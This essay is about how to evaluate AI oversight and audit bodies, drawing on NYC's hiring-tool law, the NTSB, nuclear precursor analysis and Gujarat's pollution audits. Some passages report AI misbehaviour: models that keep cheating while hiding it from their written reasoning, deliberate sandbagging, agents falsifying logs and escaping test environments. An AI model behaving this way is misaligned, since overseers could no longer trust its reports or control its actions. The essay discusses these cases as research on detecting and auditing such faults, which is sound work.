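New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, is an older test case. Employers that use automated tools to screen candidates must have an independent auditor check the tools every year for bias by sex, race and ethnicity. They must also post the results and tell candidates about the tool. The audit compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. US practice treats a selection rate below 80% of the most-selected group's rate as a sign of possible discrimination, but the law doesn't ban tools that fall short. The law is meant to work by informing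 job seekers so they can avoid biased tools, which gives employers and vendors a reason to make them fairer.

*Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, tested the early steps of that theory. In the study, 155 students acted as job seekers and searched for the audits and notices of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, and researchers then checked the findings and asked employers to correct mistakes, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*. The results were similar among the 267 employers that had vacancies in the city at the time, for which the students found 14 audit reports and 12 notices.

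Wright and colleagues explain why nobody can conclude from the missing audits that about 95% of employers were breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if it replaces human judgement or substantially assists it, which depends on how much weight the employer gives to the tool's output. Employers decide this for themselves, and there is no public register of tools or audits. An employer without a posted audit might use no such tool, might have decided that its tool is outside the law, might still be looking for an auditor, or might have completed an audit and kept it private. Researchers can therefore count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't, a problem the paper calls "null compliance".

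Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above the 80% mark. Perhaps most hiring tools are that even-handed, but an employer with a bad result has good reason not to publish it. The fines for not posting could in theory reach $547,500 a year, but a discrimination case could cost far more. Because the published audits are self-selected, they can't show whether hiring in the city has become fairer.

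An evaluability assessment could have caught this while the city was drafting the law. Asking how to count the covered employers would have shown that the law needed a register, or a rule that each large employer briefly declare whether it used such a tool and why it thought the law did or didn't apply.

The State Comptroller's office later audited the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* says that the audit examined whether the department had designed and carried out an effective enforcement system between July 2023 and June 2025. The Comptroller concluded that it had not. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that enforcement relied on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls about hiring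 tools to the city's 311 hotline never reached the department. It also reports that the department found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set.

The 17 are potential problems, not proven violations, but even if the state's auditors were wrong about half of them, the department would still have missed most of the rest. If a quarter of phone complaints reach the department and it spots one problem in 17, a caller with a valid complaint about a faulty audit has roughly a 1.5% chance of getting a result (0.25 × 1/17). This estimate assumes that the department would handle a complaint no better than it handled its own reviews, which may be too harsh.

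Auditors can also repeat both of the Comptroller's tests. The department has agreed to improve how it routes complaints, train its staff and, where appropriate, ask employers to demonstrate their tools. If auditors made the same calls next year and three-quarters were still misrouted, the promises would have done little to improve complaint routing, even if the department had written new procedures.

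### Scoring arrangements from documents

Test calls and second reviews take time and access, so some researchers rate governance arrangements from documents alone. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) grades six arrangements, including the EU AI Act, the UK's evaluation institute and the voluntary commitments of frontier developers, as strong, adequate, strained or failing on each of six dimensions. The dimensions include accountability, whether outsiders can correct or halt an AI system, and whether affected people can challenge decisions. The paper grades US regulation of AI medical devices as strong on accountability, partly because the regulator can recall a product or withdraw its authorisation.

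Rost designed the framework and also gave all 36 grades, and acknowledges that another analyst could reasonably differ on borderline cases, especially between adequate and strained. The usual way to find out how much this matters is to have a second person grade the same cases independently and then calculate Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

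Suppose two raters agree on 24 of the 36 grades, or 67%. If each rates 10% as strong, 35% as adequate, 40% as strained and 15% as failing, they would agree on about 32% by chance. Kappa is then about 0.51, roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement. With only one rater, kappa can't be calculated, and a reader can't tell how much a grade reflects the institution and how much it reflects Rost. Large projects such as V-Dem, which rates countries' political systems, use many experts and a statistical model of their disagreements.

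A single rater's scorecard is still useful as an organised set of evidence. Rost publishes the indicators and sources behind each grade, so critics can dispute particular claims. I would not use the scorecard to rank institutions. Rost also warns that the arrangements for the most capable AI systems tend to be the least developed, so we can't tell from the sample whether the low grades are due to capable AI or weak institutional design.

 

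Document reviews are more dependable when they ask factual questions. Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026), in *Between Niti and Nyaya*, read 49 AI governance documents from 19 US states and interviewed nine members of North Carolina's AI Leadership Council. For each rule, they recorded the date, whether it was binding, and whether it gave affected people a right or only gave an agency a duty. Two readers are more likely to agree on these points than on whether an institution is "strained". The study found that North Carolina agencies must notify people whom AI may affect, but that those people have no right they can invoke if an agency fails to do so.

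Documents can show that a power is missing, but they seldom show whether anyone uses the powers that exist. Someone reading New York's law could have spotted the missing register and the employers' discretion, but only a test call could reveal that complaints were going to the wrong place. Gaikwad and colleagues cite a review that found public records confirming implementation of fewer than 40% of 45 federal AI requirements. Agencies may have met some of the others without leaving a public trace, which is the same null compliance problem as in New York.

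### Do process measures reward paperwork?

Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, made the best-known case against this kind of checking in *The Audit Society* (1997). He argued that auditors increasingly examine an organisation's systems of control instead of the work itself. Organisations, in his account, then reshape themselves to produce what auditors can check, and the audits reassure people whether or not the work has improved.

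In 1977, the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt structures that signal conformity to accepted rules, often with little effect on daily work. Lauren Edelman found that many American employers responded to vague civil rights laws by setting up equal opportunity offices and grievance procedures, which judges came to treat as evidence of fair treatment. Gaikwad and colleagues suggest that public inventories and plans for AI may similarly win trust before people have any binding way to challenge a decision. They call this "legitimacy before protection" and present it as a risk that still needs to be tested.

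A company could meet every deadline under the White House Accord with an auditor who tests nothing important. In New York, the Comptroller reviewed how the city governs its own use of AI and raised concerns, including that the city relies on agencies to report their own tools. A city spokesperson replied that the latest annual report had "featured a record number of algorithmic tools documented", according to City & State (2026), though he also said that the city was reviewing the recommendations. A longer list is an output, and it does not resolve the concern that agencies decide what goes on it.

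Targets can make this worse. A board that must close a set number of cases will prefer easy ones, and an institute that reports how many models it tested has a reason to test each one lightly. Evaluators can reduce the problem by relying on measures that someone other than the body collects and that are hard to prepare for, since a body usually has to do the work to look good on them. The Comptroller's test calls and second reviews are examples, as is METR's attempt to trace a random sample of messages.

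Even when nobody has gamed a measure of delivery, a good result doesn't prove that a body is effective, because the body may be delivering the wrong remedy. Failed delivery can come close to proving that it is ineffective, since a recommendation that never reaches a developer can't change what the developer does.

A rough calculation shows that poor delivery is stronger evidence against a board than good delivery is in its favor. Suppose a new board has an even chance of being effective, and that effective boards deliver their work well 90% of the time and ineffective ones 50% of the time. Good delivery then raises the chance that the board is effective from 50% to 64%, while poor delivery lowers it to 17%. If paperwork is so easy to produce that ineffective boards appear to deliver well 80% of the time, good delivery raises the chance only to 53%.

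The rule about failed delivery has an exception, because a body may work in a way that its theory of change leaves out, most obviously through deterrence. A developer might tighten its test environments because a board could investigate, even if the board rarely does. An employer in New York might have dropped a biased tool to avoid publishing an audit of it, and a count of posted audits would miss that. An evaluator who suspects deterrence should add it to the theory of change and ask companies what they changed and why. But deterrence also depends partly on delivery, since employers who learn that most complaints never reach the regulator have little reason to fear it.

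## Which early signs can stand in for harm prevented?

An evaluator can also look past delivery to later steps in the theory of change, such as how many test environments still have an open route to the internet. An early sign used in place of an outcome that can't be observed yet is called a surrogate measure. Doctors have relied on surrogates for decades, for example by judging blood-pressure drugs by their effect on blood pressure before anyone can count strokes, and they have learned that a plausible surrogate can be badly misleading.

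### What makes a surrogate valid

The statistician Ross Prentice set out the standard test in 1989. Take an incident board whose surrogate is the number of open routes and whose outcome is the number of times models escape from tests. Prentice's criteria would then be:

1. The board's work reduces the number of open routes.
2. The board's work reduces escapes.
3. Developers with fewer open routes have fewer escapes.
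4. Once we know how many open routes a developer has, knowing whether the board dealt with that developer tells us nothing more about its escapes.

The fourth criterion means that the board's whole effect must run along a single chain:

**board's recommendation → fewer open routes → fewer escapes**

If two developers each have five open routes and only one developer deals with the board, they should have the same escape rate on average. If the developer that deals with the board has a higher rate, the board is affecting escapes in some way other than by changing the number of open routes. Perhaps that developer's engineers watch their agents less closely because they think the board is watching.

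The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, is the classic warning against skipping the fourth criterion. Doctors knew that heart attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed the extra beats, so doctors prescribed them to prevent deaths. CAST first gave patients the drugs openly and kept only those whose extra beats the drugs suppressed. It then randomly assigned them to stay on their drug or take a placebo. Echt and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1991 that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, against 26 of the 743 on placebo. The drugs had improved the surrogate measure in every patient compared, but they more than doubled the death rate, probably because they sometimes set off more dangerous rhythms.

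AI oversight could go wrong in the same way. In 2025 Baker and colleagues, a team mostly at OpenAI, penalised a model whenever its written reasoning showed that it meant to cheat on a task. With enough of this training, the model stopped writing about cheating but kept cheating. An audit body that judged developers by how often their models' reasoning contained signs of misconduct could push them towards that kind of training. Its figures would improve while the models became harder to monitor.

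Checking Prentice's second and fourth criteria requires data on the outcome, but evaluators need a surrogate precisely when they lack those data. Nobody can therefore prove a surrogate valid for a new oversight body. The best an evaluator can do is choose a surrogate close to the outcome, so that the body has fewer ways to affect the outcome without affecting it, and look for evidence that the surrogate has worked in older fields.

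### Near misses

Near misses are close to actual harm and far more common. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm. It also cites an estimate of up to 300 near misses for each harmful event. If there is one harmful event a year, the square-root formula gives 46 years of data on each side to detect a halving of the rate. Counting near misses instead could cut that to about eight weeks on each side.

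Near misses can stand in for harm only if the two fall together. Near misses did point to the danger at Washington's Reagan National Airport, where a passenger jet and an army helicopter collided on 29 January 2025, killing all 67 people on board. Investigators later counted 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when an airliner and a helicopter came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other there. In 85 of them, the gap was under 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. This is suggestive, but people looked closely at these records because there had been a crash. Checking whether close encounters predict collisions would mean counting them at other airports too, including those that have had no collisions.

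Before an explosion killed 15 workers at its Texas City refinery in 2005, BP had taken a falling rate of personal injuries as a sign that its refineries were safe. An independent panel led by former Secretary of State James Baker concluded that this was a mistake, since injuries such as slips and falls have different causes from explosions. For AI, a fall in small policy violations by chatbots might similarly be no evidence that agents are less likely to break into other companies' systems. A near miss is a better stand-in when it is an early stage of the harm in question.

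People also have to report near misses to someone who records them. In American aviation, a pilot or controller can send a confidential report to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the regulator. NASA removes identifying details, and with some exceptions the FAA can't use a report to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since the mid-1970s. NASA cautions that they can't show how common a problem is, because people choose whether to file them.

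Researchers can sometimes estimate the share of incidents that go unreported. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites a study that estimated that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife reached the FAA's records. When the reported share is that high and steady, a fall in the count probably means that there were fewer collisions.

Copying the aviation system has proved difficult. The US rail regulator set up a confidential reporting scheme, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railroads joined, and some later left because they thought it ineffective. AI developers may be closer to the railroads than to the airlines. They compete hard over technical information, and they have almost no labour unions, which help run some of the FAA's other reporting programmes. GovAI proposes extending mandatory reporting to near misses, which would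 avoid relying on companies to volunteer but would probably make reports less candid.

### Giving a near miss a probability

Some near misses come much closer to disaster than others, but a raw count gives them all equal weight. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission deals with this through its Accident Sequence Precursor programme, which began in 1979. For each serious event at a reactor, analysts estimate the probability that it would have led to core damage, in which the fuel overheats and starts to melt. They class the event as a precursor if that probability is at least one in a million, and as a "significant" precursor if it is at least one in a thousand.

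Analysts begin with a model of the plant that lists the sequences of failures leading to core damage. They set the chance of failure to 1 for equipment that failed during the event. Equipment that worked keeps its usual chance of failing, because it might have failed that day. They multiply the chances along each sequence to get its probability, then add these to get the total probability of core damage.

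Here is a simplified example with invented figures. A storm cuts a plant off from the electricity grid while one of its two emergency generators is in pieces for repair. The other generator starts, as it does 97% of the time. If it had failed too, there would have been a 10% chance of the backup cooling giving out before power returned. The probability of core damage given this event is

1 × 0.03 × 0.1 = 0.003

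or three in a thousand, a significant precursor even though nothing was damaged. With both generators in working order, and if they fail independently, it would have been 0.03 × 0.03 × 0.1, or nine in 100,000.

A fault can count even if no storm cuts grid power while it lasts. If the generator was out of service for 30 days, and the plant loses grid power on average 0.03 times a year, the chance of losing power in that period was about 0.25%. Multiplying this by the extra risk from the missing generator if power was lost (0.003 − 0.00009) gives about seven in a million, which is above the threshold.

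The method can give large weight to an event that hurt nobody. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 2002, workers found that acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold the pressure. The Commission's analysts put the added probability of core damage at about six in a thousand. The Commission has also reported the number of significant precursors to Congress as a performance measure, and an AI oversight body would need something close to this.

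Even so, the surrogate is unproven in Prentice's sense. No American power reactor has suffered core damage since Three Mile Island in 1979, so nobody can check whether years with more precursors are followed by more meltdowns. Support for the surrogate comes from reactor physics and decades of data on how often pumps, valves and generators fail. It is also limited by the plant model, which assigns no probability to accident sequences that nobody thought of.

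An AI version might start with an agent that finds an open route from a test environment to the internet. Suppose the remaining safeguards are a monitor that misses the agent one time in five, an outside target whose defences fail one time in ten, and staff who review the logs too late one time in four. If they fail independently, the chance of serious harm is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.25, or five in a thousand. But if the monitor and the staff both depend on logs that the agent can falsify, as agents did in the Hugging Face case, the same false entries may defeat both. In the worst case, the staff fail whenever the monitor fails, and the chance rises to 0.2 × 0.1, or 20 in a thousand.

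Nobody has the figures to calculate how close an AI incident came to causing harm, as nuclear analysts do for reactor events. People disagree about which AI harms to count, whereas nuclear analysts have an agreed end point, core damage. Pump failure rates come from thousands of similar pumps over many years, but AI developers replace their models within months, and a more capable model may get past a safeguard that stopped the previous one. Reactor operators must also report events to the regulator in detail. About 400 scientists from 34 countries called in October for an international body that would keep a registry of significant AI security incidents, according to *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (Report, 2026). A registry would supply the events, but developers would still have to test their safeguards often enough to supply the failure rates. Until then,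 an AI oversight body could sort incidents into broad classes by how many safeguards were left. An incident with one safeguard left is more alarming than one with four left, even if no one can say by how much.

### Whether anyone follows the recommendations

For an incident board, the most obvious stand-in is uptake, the share of its recommendations that others carry out. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates every US civil aviation accident and major accidents on rail, roads, water and pipelines, has tracked uptake for decades. It can't regulate transport or begin enforcement action (NTSB, *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*, 2026), so it prevents accidents mainly by persuading others. Its chairwoman, Jennifer Homendy, writes in NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* that the agency measures success in "what does not occur", which makes its full impact hard to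 quantify.

A regulator or company that receives an NTSB recommendation writes back to explain what it has done. NTSB staff assess the reply and draft a classification for the Board's members to approve. A recommendation closes as acceptable if the recipient did what the Board asked, did more, or took another step that the Board accepts. The replies and classifications are in a public database, so outsiders can check how the Board judged its own results.

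| NTSB recommendations | Number |
|---|---|
| New in 2025 | 131 |
| Closed in 2025, acceptable | 113 |
| Closed in 2025, unacceptable | 12 |
| Closed since 1967 | Over 13,000, with 82% implemented |
| Open at the end of 2025 with an unacceptable response (federal transport agencies and the Coast Guard only) | 197 |

Of the 125 recommendations that closed in 2025, 113 (90%) closed acceptably. Dividing 113 by the 131 new recommendations would not give a valid success rate, because many of those closed in 2025 date from earlier years. The Board also counts a new recommendation once, however many organisations receive it, but counts a closed one separately for each recipient. Counted by recipient, the 131 new recommendations become 302.

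Even that figure makes the recipients look more responsive than they are. In 2025, the Board closed 43 recommendations to federal transport agencies and the Coast Guard, 36 of them acceptably, while 197 others remained open with responses it considered unacceptable. A refused recommendation can stay open for years without affecting the closure rate. There is no sign that the NTSB leaves refusals open to improve its figures, but a less scrupulous body could do so.

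The rate also leaves out changes made without a recommendation. The Board recorded 356 of these "safety actions" in 2025. For example, after a light rail vehicle hit the end of the track in Norristown, Pennsylvania, the transit authority worked with investigators and cut approach speeds at the ends of its lines from 15 to 5 mph. Some operators would have made such changes anyway, so crediting the NTSB with all 356 would overstate its effect.

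### Right but ignored

Over the past two decades, the NTSB has repeatedly recommended ADS-B In, equipment that receives the positions of other aircraft and can warn pilots of a collision. It did so again after a midair collision near Ketchikan, Alaska, in 2019, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Chair Testifies Before Senate Commerce Committee on DCA Crash Investigation*. The FAA doesn't require ADS-B In, though in most busy airspace it does require ADS-B Out, which broadcasts an aircraft's own position.

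After the Washington collision, the Board simulated how such a system would have performed. The jet's crew would have heard a first warning 59 seconds before impact and a second 35 seconds before (NTSB, 2026). Homendy told senators that the accident would not have happened if the jet had had the equipment. The simulation supports a slightly weaker claim, since the pilots would still have had to find and avoid the helicopter, but nearly a minute is a long time to do so.

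The case shows the difference between a body's quality, meaning how often its diagnosis and remedy are right, and its influence, meaning how often others act on them. An evaluator who looked only at uptake would mark the NTSB down for some of its best advice, and could overrate a body with great influence but poor judgement. If a board is right 90% of the time and others adopt 20% of its recommendations, regardless of which are right, about 18% are both right and adopted. For a board that is right half the time with 60% uptake, the figure is 30%, but companies will also spend money on another 30% that don't help.

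An oversight body with little influence needs a different remedy from one that does poor work. Replacing the investigators would not have gotten ADS-B In required, because the obstacle was the FAA and Congress. The Senate unanimously passed a bill requiring the equipment in December 2025, but House members objected to the cost for small aircraft. Homendy replied that portable receivers start at about $400, though refitting an airliner costs around $50,000. A rival House bill would not have covered all the aircraft the NTSB wanted to include, and the Board declined to support it in late February 2026. Because the disagreement is partly about money, refusing a recommendation is not always evidence of neglect.

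Influence can also vary within a single investigation. In March 2025 the NTSB issued urgent recommendations about the airspace around the airport, and the Secretary of Transportation acted on them immediately.

Hindsight can distort a separate judgment of the quality of recommendations, because people easily remember the ignored warning that preceded a disaster and forget the hundreds that preceded nothing. An evaluator should therefore take all the recommendations that recipients refused, say, ten years ago and count how many would have prevented an accident that has happened since.

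AI auditors are also likely to have correct findings ignored. Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, says outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). Truth commissions, too, depend on governments that may shelve their recommendations.

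### Meta's Oversight Board

The closest case in the technology industry is the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its decisions about what people may post on its platforms. Kenji Yoshino, a constitutional law professor and one of the Board's roughly 20 members, told Lawfare that it checks Meta's decisions against the company's own standards and international human rights law, much as a court reviews government action. Meta must follow the Board's rulings on particular posts, but it only has to respond to the Board's broader policy recommendations.

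The Board has made hundreds of recommendations, and by its own account Meta has agreed to at least some changes in response to 75% of them, according to *Meta isn’t setting its Oversight Board free just yet*. That standard is generous because it counts partial and complete changes the same. The Board's transparency reports have used finer categories, separating recommendations whose implementation Meta demonstrated with published information from those Meta only says it carried out and those it declined or reframed. Outsiders should look at the first category. The Board, which has an interest in appearing influential, does the scoring, but Meta controls much of the evidence.

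The 75% figure does not show which advice Meta refuses. In September 2026 the Board called Meta's rules "consistently and fundamentally inadequate" for AI-generated content, after a fake video of a Scottish politician stayed up without a label. Engadget's *Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'* notes that Meta has not agreed to many of the Board's recent recommendations on labelling such content. After Brazil's 2022 election, the Board also asked Meta to publish measures of how well its election safeguards work. IANS's *Oversight Board criticises Meta over election-related moderation errors* reports that four years later the company still publishes totals, such as the number of accounts removed, but no adequate measure of effectiveness.

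Uptake measures how a company responds to the questions it receives, so the score misses the largest gap, which is the decisions a company makes without consulting its overseer. In January 2025 Meta overhauled its policies on fact-checking and moderation without the Board's input. A coalition of more than 250 advocates, researchers and fact-checkers then urged the Board's members to resign together, according to Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta's Oversight Board to resign in protest*. An evaluator should also list the company's most important decisions of the year and count how many the overseer had a chance to influence.

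The Board now wants other companies to learn from it. On 1 October, two days after the White House Accord, it addressed an open letter to the people building AI, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026). In Tech Policy Press' *What AI Companies Can Learn From the Oversight Board*, two members want AI overseers to apply widely accepted standards from outside the company, and want the public to see what an overseer decides, how it decides and how the company responds. Another member, Suzanne Nossel, draws on her experience at the Board in *Tying Tech to the Mast* (2026) to assess what effective AI oversight would require.

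Publication is the most useful of these features for an evaluator, who can score uptake only if both the recommendation and the reply are public. But the members are also promoting their own institution, and the Board's independence has limits. Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* points out that the Board relies on Meta for funding. When the Board tested ten AI models from several companies in 2026, it had no formal way to make any of the companies respond.

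### Gaming the signs, and weighting against it

People have reasons to distort each of these measures. Companies can keep near-miss counts low by reading the definition narrowly. When some American states exempted encrypted data from their rules on reporting data breaches, companies didn't report breaches in which thieves had also taken the key. States that closed this loophole later saw 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches, according to research that *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* describes. Complaints were a good check because customers made them, so companies could not lower the number by reinterpreting the rule. Analysts can lower precursor scores by assuming that the remaining safeguards are more reliable than they are. A second team would catch some of this by redoing a sample of the calculations.

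A board can raise its uptake by issuing easy recommendations, asking companies for things they already plan to do, or splitting one request into ten. Weighting each recommendation by the risk it would remove makes these tactics less effective. The two boards below are imaginary.

| | Board A | Board B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations issued | 20 | 5 |
| Adopted | 18 | 2 |
| Plain uptake | 90% | 40% |
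| Serious incidents a year that adopted recommendations prevent | 18 × 0.02 = 0.36 | 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 |
| Serious incidents a year that refused ones would have prevented | 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 | 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 |
| Risk-weighted uptake | 0.36 / 1.36 = 26% | 0.8 / 2.0 = 40% |

Board A's plain uptake is more than twice Board B's, yet Board B prevents more than twice as many incidents. The total prevented is a better guide than either percentage, because a board's score shouldn't fall when it adds a cheap fix to its list.

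Weighting recommendations by difficulty separately measures how much persuading the board did. Before any company replies, independent raters would estimate how likely each recommendation is to be adopted. If they expected companies to adopt 19 of Board A's 20 recommendations and one of Board B's five, and companies adopted 18 and two, Board A fell one short and Board B got one more than expected. A difference of one recommendation could be luck, so this comparison needs several years of results.

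The weights given to a board's recommendations are judgements, and a board that set its own could rate every recommendation as vital. Outsiders should set the weights and publish them with the recommendations. They will rarely be able to tell whether a recommendation would prevent 0.4 incidents a year or 0.2, but they can often tell when one matters ten times more than another, so they should use broad classes weighted 1, 10 and 100 instead of decimals. If a board's rank changes when the weights become 1, 5 and 25, the evidence is too weak to rank it.

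## Can the overseers themselves be tested?

Weighting a board's recommendations by risk assumes that its findings are correct. Outsiders can check the findings of auditors and evaluators without waiting for harm, because a fault such as an open route to the internet or a hidden behavior in a model already exists on the day of the audit. The four main ways to measure how often auditors succeed are to plant faults for them to find, re-measure a sample of what they measured, have a second team repeat the audit, and compare the faults that two independent teams found.

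### Planted faults

In a planted-fault test, someone hides defects in a system, and an auditor tries to find them without being told what they are. For an AI audit body, the defects might include a monitor that ignores one type of file, or an activity log that agents can edit. The share the auditor finds is an estimate of its detection rate.

A short test gives a very rough estimate of an auditor's detection rate. If an auditor finds 8 of 10 planted faults, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 44% to 97%, so the auditor might miss more than half of all faults or almost none. Finding 80 of 100 would narrow the interval to between 71% and 87%. This uncertainty carries over to estimates of how many real faults exist. If the auditor who found 8 of 10 planted faults also found 20 real ones, the best estimate is 25 real faults in total, but there could be anywhere from about 21 to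 45.

The test also needs clean cases, because an auditor who calls everything faulty will find every planted fault. Suppose 10 of 100 models have a hidden fault, and an auditor catches 80% of the faulty models but flags 20% of the clean ones. The auditor will flag 8 faulty models and 18 clean ones, so fewer than a third of the warnings will be right.

Taylor, Black and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK's AI Security Institute, ran a blind test of whether sandbagging can be detected (*Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, 2025). Sandbagging means concealing an ability during a test, which could lead an institute to underrate a dangerous model. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on purpose, and a second team spent 160 hours of work trying to identify them. The second team classified only one model correctly, missing one sandbagger and raising false alarms on all three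 harmless models. With another 80 hours and permission to retrain the models, it classified two correctly, which it could have matched by flagging all five. Taylor and colleagues say that one team and ten models, including five from a practice round, are too few to give a detection rate. Still, the result is a good reason to doubt a clean report from an institute that has never run such a test on itself.

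### Tests of AI auditors

Human auditors have done better at finding a hidden objective. In 2025 Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that rewarded it during training, then asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). This is encouraging, but with only four teams the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 19% to 99%, and all four examined the same model with the same fault.

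People can take such a test only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but AI agents can start afresh each time. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave an AI investigator the same kind of challenge that human teams had faced, and it found the hidden goal. Anthropic uses the agents to help audit its own Claude models, so the agents' accuracy already affects real audits.

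AuditBench is a much larger test. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours, such as inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, in four ways each. This produced 56 models, which they trained not to confess. An AI agent questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. They ran the agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools, and counted a run as a success if any of the ten guesses was right.

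With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool, which automatically gave the model many varied pieces of text to continue, raised this to 58.0%. These rates probably overstate the agent's ability in one respect, because every model had a planted behaviour and wrong guesses, including false alarms, did not lower the score. The 896 runs for each set of tools also cover only 14 different behaviours, so the rates are less certain than the number of runs suggests.

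More evidence did not always help. When Sheshadri and colleagues gave the agent a file of 50 conversations between another auditing tool and the model, its success rate fell to 30.9%. Agents that read the file's summaries questioned the model about a third as often, and half of them used their questions to pursue theories from the file. Human auditors who start from a developer's dossier may make the same mistake.

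### Are planted faults like real ones?

A planted fault may be easier or harder to find than a real one, so critics can reasonably ask whether these scores mean anything. AuditBench partly supports this doubt. Averaged across the tools, the agent succeeded on 51.3% of runs with the easiest group of models and 22.2% with the hardest, though the two groups had the same 14 behaviours and differed only in their training. In the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, so an auditor that had tested its tools only on easy models would have trusted them too much.

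An auditor's score on planted faults is a poor estimate of how many real faults the auditor will find, and it could be too high or too low. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planting a fault through narrow training changes a small and fairly readable part of a model, which may make the fault easier to find than one that emerges from ordinary training. Taylor and colleagues, however, think their deliberately trained sandbaggers may be harder to catch than models that came to sandbag by accident.

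A test with planted faults can still expose a bad auditor, because one that overlooks a log any agent can edit is unlikely to notice subtler problems. To make a good score more informative, the tester can plant faults in several ways and publish the lowest detection rate along with the average. The tester could also draw on past incidents, for example by rebuilding the environment from which Anthropic's model submitted real visa applications, changing the details so that nobody recognises the case, and seeing whether an auditor notices the open route to the internet. Someone other than the auditor should choose the faults, and the auditor shouldn't know which of its jobs is the test, since most people work harder when they expect one.

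### Back-checks: the Gujarat experiment

Back-checks avoid the problem of artificial faults because they test the auditor's ordinary work. An independent checker repeats a random sample of the auditor's measurements soon afterwards and compares the results. The best evidence on back-checks comes from audits of industrial pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Since 1996, plants in Gujarat with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plant chooses and pays the auditor. Before the experiment, regulators, auditors and plants all agreed that the audits were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant would cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

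Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to change the system for about half of 473 plants, which they chose at random. The reform ran for two years, 2009 and 2010, and had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
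3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of the plants that had kept the old system. The researchers could then compare auditors' reports with the plants' actual pollution under both systems.

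| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the legal limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
| Particulate readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just under the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |

"Just under the limit" means between 75% and 100% of it. Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particulates, but back-checks showed that 59% exceeded it. The cluster of reports just below the limit suggests that auditors were inventing figures that looked compliant without attracting attention. The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%.

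Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants where the pool paid them, so that their income no longer depended on pleasing the plant. Better firms joining the scheme therefore can't explain the whole improvement.

The plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at the reformed plants was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others (a standard deviation measures the usual spread of readings). Nearly all of the fall was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance. The regulator's penalties explain this pattern quite well, because a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest audit. Among the cases it pursued, the regulator warned of closure or cut off utilities in more than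 70% of those where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of those where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

Duflo and colleagues tested the reform as a package, so they can't say how much each part contributed. Reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests the pay had an effect of its own. A few extremely dirty plants account for part of the fall in pollution, and limiting their influence on the average reduces the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The experiment lasted only two years, and back-checkers might start colluding with auditors over a longer period.

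### Auditors whom developers choose and pay

The White House Accord requires companies to hire external auditors by 31 December, and these auditors will work on much the same terms as auditors did under Gujarat's old system. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the Accord doesn't define who may do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Her firm sells AI assurance and might gain from stricter entry rules, but she is right about these gaps.

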